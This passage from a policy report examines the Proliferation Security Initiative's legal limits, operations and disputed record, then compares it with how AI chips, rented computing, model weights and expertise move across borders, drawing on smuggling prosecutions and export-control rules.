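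Any other state that wants to search the ship needs the flag state's consent. Alternatively, it can persuade the owner or operator to send the ship to a friendly port. According to Dunne, states usually ask the flag state for permission to board and the owner to divert the ship, often at the same time. Few flag states can legally order a diversion themselves, and fewer could enforce one. The master can help by changing course or showing his papers. But his cooperation does not transfer the flag state's jurisdiction, so it would not by itself entitle a foreign navy to confiscate the cargo.

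Each state controls the airspace above its own land and territorial waters, but no rule allows states to interdict aircraft in international airspace under the PSI. Nobody can search an aircraft in flight, so a state can either refuse to let a suspicious flight cross its airspace or require it to land for inspection as a condition of crossing. Turkey set this condition, outside the PSI, for an Iranian cargo aircraft bound for Syria, and found small arms and mortar shells on board when it stopped at Diyarbakir. In an extreme case, a state can send fighters to force an aircraft down, but it must not endanger the people in it. A state that turns flights away has to expect other governments to turn away its own aircraft.

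The PSI does not cover government ships, aircraft or trucks. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) gives the example of a Pakistani C-130 transport aircraft that collected missiles in North Korea. No state could lawfully have intercepted it under the PSI. A government that uses its own transport can therefore avoid much of the risk that Khan's partners took by using commercial shipping.

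### Following one container

Suppose a factory in state A makes parts for a centrifuge plant in state E. A ship carries the parts in a container to a port in state B, where dockworkers move the container to a second ship, registered in state C and owned by a company in state D. An intelligence service in another country learns what is in the container. The table applies the rules above, and Dunne's scenarios, to each stage of the journey.

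| Where the container is | Who can open it | Legal ground | What could block them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port in A | A's customs | A's export controls | The goods need no licence, or the warning comes after the ship has sailed |
| Quay in B | B's customs | B's trans-shipment controls, or UN sanctions that B has put into its law | B's law exempts goods passing through |
| High seas | C's officers, or a foreign navy with C's permission | C's jurisdiction as flag state | C refuses or does not answer; nobody can reach the container |
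| Territorial waters of a state along the route | The coastal state, though most governments think it may not | A national law against carrying such cargo | Innocent passage |
| Friendly port, after a diversion | That port's customs | The port state's law | The company in D will not divert the ship |
| Port in E | E's customs | E's law | E wants the goods |

The container is easiest to stop in state A. Prosecutors also have the best chance of bringing a case there, because any offence will probably be against A's export controls. In the Libyan case, however, state A was Malaysia, which had no law against exporting the parts.

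B is the next best place. A trans-shipped container may wait on the quay or in a warehouse for some time, so customs officers can inspect it without delaying either ship. If the container stayed on the first ship, officers would have to identify it from the manifest and unload it during a short stop at B. Their legal powers would usually be narrower too, often limited to goods that break UN sanctions.

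The officers also have to decide how sure they need to be. The PSI does not define "reasonable suspicion", and in some countries customs will act only on evidence of an actual offence. In other countries, the authorities must pay the costs if they hold a cargo that turns out to be legal. An officer in B who has only a short message from a foreign intelligence service that does not give its source may reasonably decide to let the container go.

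Once the second ship is at sea, C's permission may be of little use. Dunne doubts that a boarding party could reach, open and search the right container on a loaded ship, and the manifest is unlikely to show that the goods are dangerous. The ship would probably have to go to port anyway. D's government has no jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, but it may have more influence than C because it has jurisdiction over the owner. If D has endorsed the statement, it has also promised not to let people under its jurisdiction carry such cargoes. It can remind the owner of this, and prosecute the owner if D's law makes the shipment a crime.

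Officials at the port would normally unload the container from the diverted ship and let the ship and crew continue, unless they suspected either of involvement. They would then probably try to send the goods back to A. If the ship reaches E before it is diverted, states can do nothing more under the PSI.

### How the PSI runs

The PSI has no founding treaty, secretariat or budget. Its members call it "an activity not an organization", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. Governments send and answer requests mostly through existing intelligence, diplomatic and police channels, though each is supposed to name a point of contact.

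The Initiative's closest equivalent to a governing body is the Operational Experts Group, which consists of military, police, intelligence and foreign ministry officials from 21 of the endorsing states. At meetings that usually last two days, they discuss real cases, plan exercises and settle procedural questions by consensus. In 2009 the group accepted the United States' offer to act as "focal point" and keep track of these decisions. The state that hosts a meeting chairs it, and a member that trains or recruits other countries usually pays the costs itself.

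PSI members put much of their effort into exercises, and held more than 85 exercises and workshops between 2003 and 2018. Some are live exercises with real ships and aircraft, while others are tabletop exercises in which officials work through an imaginary case. In the early years navies practised boarding ships on the high seas, the situation endorsing states are least likely to face. Even in 2012 the US Navy led three of the four live exercises. Dunne prefers a tabletop exercise held in Dubai that year, in which officials had to deal with a suspicious container in port and work out what their laws allowed.

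In December 2007 New Zealand's foreign ministry published a short handbook for the PSI, the *Model National Response Plan*. It is meant to help governments prepare for a request, so that officials can judge the information, decide what to do and get people to the port before the cargo leaves. In 2011 the Operational Experts Group began a programme to share training and other tools, but two years later Dunne found no visible effect on the PSI's work.

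The meetings and exercises have continued. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* lists a 2025 exercise in France and regional meetings that year for the Balkans and for the Nordic and Baltic countries.

### Agreements for boarding ships

The United States has made its own agreements to speed up flag-state consent. By August 2018 it had signed 11, according to the Congressional Research Service:

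- 2004: Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama
- 2005: Belize, Croatia and Cyprus
- 2007: Malta and Mongolia
- 2008: the Bahamas
- 2010: Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines

Most of these countries offer flags of convenience, meaning that they register ships whose owners are based elsewhere. The first three have the largest merchant fleets by tonnage, so a few agreements covered a large share of commercial shipping. The agreements typically give the flag state two hours to refuse an American request to board. This removes much of the delay that made consent impractical for the *BBC China*. That ship's flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, did not sign an agreement until seven years later.

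Permission to board does not necessarily include permission to seize the cargo. As of 2013, no other member of the Operational Experts Group had signed agreements similar to those of the United States, and no public record showed how often the United States had used its own.

A 2005 protocol to the SUA convention, a 1988 treaty on the "suppression of unlawful acts" at sea, applies the same idea more widely. States that join the protocol must make it a crime to transport nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by sea. The crime also covers equipment and software that would contribute significantly to making such weapons, if the person transporting them intends that use. For dual-use goods, prosecutors would therefore have to prove intent, which was difficult in the case against the Tinners.

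The protocol also sets out how one member can ask another for consent to board its ships, and the other must answer as quickly as possible. It has been in force since July 2010, but only for states that have ratified it. In 2013, some members of the Operational Experts Group had not signed it. An Arms Control Association fact sheet reviewed in March 2022 still listed joining the protocol among the steps that the PSI encourages states to take.

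### Security Council Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It applies to every state, including those that have not endorsed the PSI. Governments must criminalise the trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups and individuals, and control the materials used to make them. Their laws must cover the export, transit, trans-shipment, re-export, financing and transport of such goods, and control who finally receives them. These are largely the laws that Malaysia and Dubai lacked when Khan's partners did business there.

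The United States wanted the resolution to call on states to interdict shipments if necessary. China objected to the word "interdict", and the final text calls for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" instead. The resolution does not mention the PSI or give anyone authority to stop a foreign ship.

Later resolutions on particular countries went further. From 2006 the Council banned trade in listed nuclear and missile goods with North Korea and Iran, which gave customs officers clearer grounds to hold a cargo. Resolution 1874 of 2009 set out procedures for inspecting North Korean shipments, and the Council added to them in 2017. But the Council did not simply override the flag state. Its 2010 resolution on Iran, for example, still made inspections on the high seas depend on the flag state's consent.

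All these resolutions bind governments, and most countries have to pass their own laws before officials can enforce them against a company or a ship's captain. Where those laws are missing, a customs officer who finds centrifuge parts has to release them or hold them unlawfully. In 2013 Dunne found that many states, including PSI members, still had significant gaps in their laws, and he considered this probably the greatest obstacle to making the PSI effective.

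## Has the Proliferation Security Initiative worked?

The PSI has probably made it easier for governments to stop a suspicious cargo, but nobody can show how many cargoes it has stopped. Its best-known claimed success is the seizure of Libya-bound centrifuge parts from the *BBC China*. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the PSI had proved its worth by stopping the shipment. Later that year John Bolton said the seizure had a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to disarm.

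### Who deserves credit for the BBC China?

In 2005 Boese reported that the PSI had not caused the operation. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, told him the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official who knew the operation said it was in the spirit of the PSI but not part of it.

By then the American government was becoming more careful. In May 2005 Rice, now secretary of state, said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman explained that other efforts had contributed and that the PSI had been at an early stage. But *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2009), a monograph by former American officials who had helped to create the PSI, still calls the *BBC China* the PSI's first and most important interdiction.

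Wolf's account fits the dates better. The CIA and MI6 had followed the network since 2000, and PSI members agreed on their principles only a month before the *BBC China* docked at Taranto. Germany had also stopped the aluminium tubes for North Korea in April 2003, before Bush announced the initiative. The four governments that stopped the ship were all founding members, so their officials may have found it easier to work together that October. But there is no public evidence that any of them acted differently because of the PSI.

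Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary of state, told Boese that the question was irrelevant. He said it was "impossible to say" whether an interdiction by several PSI countries was a PSI interdiction, and that the initiative existed to make such operations easier. This is a reasonable description of its purpose. It also means that the *BBC China* interdiction cannot prove the PSI's worth, although Rice and Bolton had used it as proof.

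### Why is there no agreed test?

Dunne asks separately which activities fall within the PSI and how far the PSI caused them. The activities range from warning a company about a suspicious buyer to shadowing a ship. Governments did many of these things before 2003 and still do them without mentioning the PSI, and no official body decides which ones count as PSI activities.

American officials have defined success very broadly. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* quotes one who said in 2008 that the PSI succeeds when "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". That would include a seizure that a customs service would have made anyway.

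The official totals are therefore hard to interpret. In May 2005 Rice claimed 11 successes in nine months. In June 2006 Robert Joseph, Bolton's successor, said PSI partners had prevented transfers about two dozen times in the year to April. A month later he said the PSI had helped stop more than 30 shipments. The Congressional Research Service warns that these interdictions might have happened without the PSI. Even a real increase in interdictions could reflect more smuggling or better intelligence. By 2013, Dunne found, members had become reluctant to count anything except endorsing states.

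### The cases governments have described

In May 2008, at a conference for the PSI's fifth anniversary, the American government described five interdictions but did not name the countries that carried them out.

| Date | Cargo | What happened | Legal ground given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran, usable in its heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip | National export controls |
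| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, reportedly usable in missiles | A third country stopped them, and they went back to the supplier's country | Security Council Resolution 1696 |
| February 2007 | American equipment for Syria, usable for testing missile parts | Port authorities seized it and returned it to the United States | None |
| April 2007 | A chemical for Iran, usable in rocket propellant | The cargo went to an Asian port instead, and the government there sent it back | Resolution 1737 |
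| June 2007 | Suspected missile goods from North Korea for Syria | A country refused to let the Syrian aircraft cross its airspace, after an American warning | Resolution 1718 |

Nobody boarded a ship at sea in any of these cases. That fits Dunne's finding that most PSI interdictions take place in port. They usually involve containers of dual-use goods that are about to leave the country or are waiting for a second ship. Boardings in international waters are extremely rare.

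Four of the five transactions were illegal under national or international law, so, as Boese points out, nobody can know whether governments would have stopped them without the PSI. The refused export licence is particularly weak evidence, because a government with export controls could already have acted on an American tip in 2002. The refusal of airspace is somewhat better evidence, since it is one of the specific actions endorsing states promise to take. But the Security Council had also told every UN member, in Resolution 1718, to cooperate against North Korea's missile trade.

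Some later interdictions had little to do with PSI membership. *Interdiction*, a paper by Valencia from about 2010, reports that India blocked a North Korean aircraft on its way to Iran in August 2008, at the United States' request. In December 2009 Thailand seized a large shipment of North Korean arms at Bangkok airport after an American tip. India has never endorsed the PSI and Thailand did so only in 2012, so American intelligence and a willing government were enough in both cases. Australia, a founding member, announced in February 2010 that it had blocked shipments that Iran might have used in its nuclear programme.

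Other searches found nothing. Hong Kong detained the North Korean freighter *Kang Nam 1* in 2006, but it was carrying no cargo. In August 2009 India searched another North Korean ship, the *Mu San*, on suspicion that it was taking reactor equipment to Myanmar, and found nothing illegal.

### What did the auditors find?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly asked for better evidence. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) found that none of the American agencies involved in the PSI had a way to measure the results of their work on it. The State and Defense departments also had no written strategy for resolving problems that hindered interdictions, although GAO had recommended one in 2006. The two departments had concentrated on 19 other leading members and had much weaker relations with more than 70 others.

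GAO's next audit, *Proliferation Security Initiative* (2012), found that American officials had taken part in 22 PSI activities in three years and that the number of endorsing states had risen from 93 to 98. The auditors still could not tell how far this had improved efforts against proliferation. They suggested checking whether countries whose officials had received training later strengthened their laws.

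The State Department disagreed, writing in 2015 that the PSI was not suited to such measures. Congress ended the requirement for annual reports the same year. GAO eventually closed its recommendation after the departments offered the PSI's programme for sharing training and tools as a framework. State's version, however, included no performance measures.

The State Department made a valid point about counting seizures, but GAO's suggestion was practical. Auditors don't need secret information to find out whether a country has banned trans-shipping centrifuge parts. The answer would show whether the PSI is closing the gaps in national law that limit it.

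The PSI at least costs little. According to GAO's *Proliferation Security Initiative*, the Defense Department reported spending about $519,000 on it in one year. That figure excludes other agencies' costs and the ordinary cost of running navies and customs services. Even so, the initiative would not have to stop many shipments to justify spending on this scale.

### What nobody can know

Members keep some operations secret even from each other, so even the United States does not have a full list of them. Publicity might deter smugglers, but governments usually decide that protecting their sources matters more.

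Shipments that were never sent are even harder to count. In the 2009 monograph, former American officials claim that the PSI has deterred some smugglers, but admit that this is difficult to prove. They add that others have changed their methods to avoid interdiction. A fall in seizures could therefore mean either that there is less smuggling or that smugglers are hiding it better.

Even when a ship is seen to turn back, it is hard to prove that it was deterred. In mid-2009 an American destroyer followed the *Kang Nam 1* as it sailed towards Myanmar, apparently with banned cargo, until it abruptly returned to North Korea. The head of the US Navy credited a new Security Council resolution. Valencia reports two other theories. American officials may have persuaded Malaysia to block the payment at a Malaysian bank, or North Korea may have sent the ship as bait to embarrass the United States.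 At least three ports had also refused to let the ship in. The PSI may have contributed to those refusals, but so may the resolution.

### The political objections

China, India and Pakistan have all questioned whether interdictions, and the PSI itself, are legal. Members reply that endorsing states may do only what national and international law already allow. That is true of the PSI's text, but what members do in practice can be more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service describes a "broken tail-light" approach, in which officials look for any available legal reason to stop a suspect transport, much as police might stop a car over a faulty light. Such a stop may be lawful, but governments that use minor irregularities to justify searching foreign ships will find it harder to complain when others do the same to theirs.

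Critics also complain that the PSI is selective. The United States has used it against trade with Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not with India or Pakistan, which also built secret networks to buy nuclear goods. An American official defended this in 2008 by saying that the end user is what matters. That is sensible for dual-use goods, and it became easier to defend from 2006, when the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran. It is less convincing for the test equipment bound for Syria, because the American account cited no resolution against that sale. Leaving out Pakistan is also awkward, since the PSI's supporters credited it with exposing the Khan network.

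The secrecy that protects sources also hides mistakes. In 1993, ten years before the PSI, the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and the episode embarrassed Washington. If customs officers open a container today and find nothing, the public may never hear about it. Governments choose which successes to describe, so those cases are weak evidence of how often the intelligence is wrong.

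Critics also see the PSI as an American project. Bush's officials designed it to work outside the United Nations, and the United States hosted 11 of the first 40 exercises, according to the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative*. Other members have since taken on more of the work, and the United States has hosted only two of the eleven exercises in the Asia-Pacific series that began in 2014. But hosting an exercise doesn't give a country a say in which ships are stopped. Interdictions begin with intelligence, which was American in many of the known cases. A government that receives an American tip can refuse to act on it but may have no way to check it. Valencia suggests that the United States could win over China and Russia by giving up sole control of these decisions, for example by letting ships under a UN flag carry out inspections on the high seas.

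The most practical objection is that important countries have not joined. The 2009 monograph named eight that the PSI most needed: Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa. Of these, only Malaysia is on the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024). China and Pakistan have supplied other countries' weapons or missile programmes, and Indonesia lies along major shipping routes.

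Members reply, correctly, that a country can help without joining, as India did in 2008, but such help depends on the country's interests each time. China once seized a shipment of vanadium, a strategic metal, bound for North Korea, but it was also restricting exports of rare minerals for its own reasons. Countries outside the PSI are a problem mainly when they do not want to help, and a promise as loose as the PSI's would probably not change that. Endorsement may be more useful in places such as Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, where Khan's partners relied on weak law and enforcement. All three have now endorsed the principles.

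### The PSI today

The PSI grew from 11 states to 116, where it still stood in June 2026. Publicnow's *Tonga Endorses the Proliferation Security Initiative* reproduces an American statement that Tonga was the 115th state to endorse it and the ninth in 2024.

Russia was once a leading member, but the PSI's *Operational Experts Group* now names 20 states in the leading group, and Russia is not among them. Italy withdrew Russia's invitation to an experts' meeting in Rome in October 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. The Russian foreign ministry protested and accused the United States and NATO of using the PSI for their own purposes, according to TASS's *Moscow protests Italy's move to block Russian delegates from PSI meeting*. Members can probably share intelligence more freely without Russia, but the group no longer includes a major supplier of nuclear and missile technology.

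Seventy countries attended the PSI's 20th anniversary meeting on the South Korean island of Jeju in 2023. According to *PSI Celebrates 20 Years* (Davenport, 2023), they agreed to work on newer problems, including cryptocurrency payments and "intangible technology transfers" (sending knowledge or files rather than goods). An American official also said Africa was underrepresented. The PSI's methods do not fit intangible transfers well, because an emailed centrifuge drawing never passes through a port.

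Exercise Pacific Shield brought experts from 26 countries to Tokyo from 2 to 4 December 2025. Forces from Japan, Australia, South Korea and the United States practised at sea, while Japanese customs officers, police and coast guards held a separate exercise in Tokyo Bay, according to AIDN's *APER Joint Statement*. New Zealand agreed to host the next exercise in 2026. In June 2026 Norway and the United States held a smaller meeting in Oslo for more than 60 officials from 13 countries. INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026) describes a day-long tabletop exercise, a demonstration in port and discussions of what to do with seized cargo. The port work in both programmes is closer than the practice at sea to what most members will have to do, but neither event shows whether members now do it better.

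### The boardings of 2025 and 2026

Several governments have recently boarded ships at sea, but mostly for reasons outside the PSI. In December 2025 the United States seized the tanker *Skipper* off Venezuela under a warrant from an American court. The warrant alone did not give the Americans grounds to board the ship, but Guyana said it was falsely flying the Guyanese flag, which gave them grounds to board it as a stateless ship.

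The next month American forces seized the *Marinera*, formerly the *Bella 1*, in the North Atlantic, again under a court warrant. This seizure was harder to justify, because the tanker had switched to the Russian flag while the Americans were chasing it. The United States treated the tanker as stateless because it had earlier flown a false flag, but Russia said it was properly registered.

France used a narrower version of the same argument against tankers suspected of helping Russia evade oil sanctions. It boarded the *Boracay* in September 2025 and the *Grinch* in January 2026 to check whether they were entitled to the flags they flew. European Union sanctions were the reason for France's interest in these ships, but not its legal ground for boarding them.

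None of these four operations was a PSI interdiction, since the tankers were suspected of breaking oil sanctions or using false flags, not of carrying weapons-related goods. The American blockade of Iran's ports in 2026 has a different legal basis. A blockade is an act of war, and the laws of war let the blockading navy stop neutral merchant ships without asking their flag states.

In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported the case closest to the PSI's purpose. Unnamed officials said that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the previous month, removed military-related cargo going from China to Iran, and let the ship continue. They described the cargo as potentially useful for Iran's conventional weapons. The PSI would not cover such cargo unless it was for missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

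The legal basis for that boarding is unclear. UN sanctions on Iran had returned in September 2025, a move China and Russia rejected, but the Security Council's rules on inspections at sea still required the flag state's consent. If the ship was registered in one of the 11 countries that have boarding agreements with the United States, American officials could have asked for consent through a procedure created for the PSI. The newspaper's account does not show that they did, and it mentions no role for the PSI in the operation.

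## Which parts of AI move through cross-border supply networks?

Someone building dangerous AI, meaning a system that could help its owner cause mass harm, might seek four things from abroad: AI chips, rented computing, model weights, and skilled people or their methods. Only chips have to be physically shipped, and their black market is the best documented. Most of the evidence comes from American efforts to limit China's access to advanced AI. Those controls depend mainly on where the buyer is based, so a smuggling case can show that chips reached China but rarely shows how they were used.

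### Chips and servers

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. A server typically holds eight of them, and developers link many servers to train a large model. The American company Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the AI chip market, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Nvidia sells mostly to companies that build servers, and the servers may pass through several distributors before they reach a user.

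The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Until 19 November 2026, companies in Malaysia and Singapore could buy the same chips without a licence, so an order from there looked legal to the seller even if the buyer meant to send the chips on to China. The American government now requires licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds the United Arab Emirates, where Khan's network had its hub.

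The US government has also allowed some sales to China itself. In late 2025 President Trump let Nvidia ship its H200 chip there, under licences that officials grant case by case. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia makes better chips than the H200. Still, chip smugglers now compete with a large legal trade, whereas the Khan network had no legal competitors when it sold centrifuges to Libya.

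Few of the people who handle a chip see its whole journey. Nvidia knows which server builder it supplied, a distributor knows the next buyer, and a freight company knows the address on the crate. A customs officer in Malaysia sees servers arriving for a data centre, which is an ordinary import. Grunewald and Fist point out that American law makes an exporter criminally liable only for a wilful violation, so companies have little reason to ask where their products end up. When they wrote, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the American and Chinese governments also limited what BIS could investigate inside China.

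Inspecting chips after delivery helps only while they are still there. The news outlet The Information reconstructed one case in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local company to place the order, and the chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian data centre before they went to China.

Weight does little to protect AI hardware from smugglers who use ordinary freight. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, who said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China, once pointed out that the company's Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. Khan's partners were ready to send Libya a 200-ton piping system by ordinary freight.

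### How many chips do smugglers bring into China?

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, these chips supplied roughly 10 per cent of the AI training capacity that China acquired that year, though the share could be from 1 to 40 per cent.

Grunewald and Fist modeled small resellers and large front companies separately. For the resellers, they multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a month. Press reports had found around 70 sellers in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, so they assumed there were between 38 and 150. They estimated that each sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The front companies are cloud providers in South and Southeast Asia that buy much larger batches directly from manufacturers and send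 part of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist weighted the two routes by probability and ran the calculation repeatedly with random values from these ranges to get a range of possible totals.

For the resellers, the result depends mostly on the estimate of annual sales per seller, because its upper limit is almost 60 times its lower one. The lower limit is close to the average in the press reports Grunewald and Fist collected, roughly 200 chips. At that rate, 70 sellers would sell only 14,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because reporters had found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and could have missed other large dealers. That is reasonable, but reporters are also more likely to hear about the biggest deals, as the paper acknowledges.

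The paper's other evidence does not narrow the range much. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a total stock of around 100,000, but some of the listings were probably fake. A Chinese start-up founder estimated that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, but this was one person's impression. The paper sometimes says the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although its own model's range begins at 10,000. Known cases make a total in the tens of thousands easy to believe, but a more exact figure would be guesswork. The estimate also covers only 2024, before the legal H200 sales and the new licence rules.

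### The American prosecutions

In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Most of these allegations come from indictments.

One of the most recent defendants is Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles. The FBI and other agencies arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send them on to China (Los Angeles Times, *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026). In one order he allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave their destination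 as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator soon told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

If every server cost as much as those 27, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers containing roughly 8,500 chips. That would be a large smuggling operation, but even if all the chips had moved in 2024, they would equal only about 6 per cent of the CNAS median estimate for that year. Lui faces more than 20 years in prison if convicted on every count.

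A bigger case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server builder. They accused one of them, a co-founder of the company, of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. He pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. If the charge is true, a senior figure at a manufacturer knew where the goods were going, and a distributor's false papers were not the main problem.

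At least one case has ended in a guilty plea. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. Prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, using false shipping papers. Singapore also charged three men in early 2025 over $390 million of servers that had gone to Malaysia, and Taiwan had nine people under indictment by October 2026 over exports of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, as Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reported.

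EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the alleged use of legitimate-looking companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Khan's partners similarly used false end-user certificates and repacked their parts in Dubai.

### Megaspeed

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. It had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That is about 15 times the value in the Lui indictment. No charges had been announced by mid-November 2026.

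American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected the company together with Singaporean police, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. But a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, which cites the New York Times. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

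On 23 November 2026 BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, one of them owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diversion, which is a much lower standard than proof. An investigation published in October 2025 claimed that around $2 billion worth of Megaspeed's chips had gone on to China, but the company says it complies with all laws. Some of the hardware may have stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers from there, which would be a different offence, or perhaps not an offence at all until recently.

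### Who uses the smuggled chips?

Most smuggled chips probably go to ordinary commercial AI. Dealers advertised them on public Chinese marketplaces, and start-ups told reporters that the chips were easy to buy. Chinese developers had commercial reasons to want Nvidia's chips, which were faster than Chinese ones and had better software. Grunewald and Fist cite a list of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. Many of the others could have used American chips that were legal at the time.

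Nobody has counted the final users, though, and the Lui indictment alleges that some of his servers went to the Chinese government. If military or intelligence projects are buying smuggled chips, BIS would struggle to find out. Chips also have far more innocent uses than centrifuge rotors, so even a complete record of deliveries would not show how they were used. The same chips can run a shopping website's recommendations one month and train a model for cyberattacks the next.

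### Rented computing

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on servers in a Malaysian data centre and exchanging data with them over the internet. Customs officers see only the original delivery of the hardware. The data centre's operator knows who pays and how much computing the customer uses, but the customer may be acting for somebody else.

Until November 2026 this appeared to be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sent the user no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia partly to serve Chinese customers. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites a New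 York Times report that a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company.

BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other countries. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers customers who rent through an intermediary, and suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

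It is hard to say how much of the earlier renting was illicit. BIS now claims that its October 2023 rule already prohibited it, but the agency had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. The companies involved could reasonably have thought they were acting within the law. The new rule also doesn't cover groups that need less computing or are based in a country not on the list, so they could rent what they needed without evading any of these controls.

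### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable hardware. A thief can send a copy abroad over the internet while the original stays where it was, as happened with Khan's bomb designs. Customs officers have almost no chance of noticing this, and the developer has the best chance because it can monitor its own computers.

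In January 2025 the United States created an export control on the weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. Stealing weights is still a crime under other laws.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so no one needs to smuggle them. The best-known leak of restricted weights also happened without a smuggling network. Meta had shared the weights of its language model LLaMA with approved researchers, and in March 2023 someone posted them on a public internet forum. After that, Meta had no practical way to recover every copy.

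A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights, by asking the model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it could see the traffic because the accounts were on its own service. Proving who was behind each account is harder. A distilled model may lack some of the original's abilities, since the questions cover only part of what the original can do.

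### Skilled people and their methods

People can carry skills across borders, as Khan did when he left the Netherlands. The closest parallel in AI is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

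Usually only an employer can notice this kind of copying, but the Dutch managers who caught Khan reading secret papers did not stop him in time. Most skill moves legally, as researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and border officials cannot tell from an engineer's passport what he knows.

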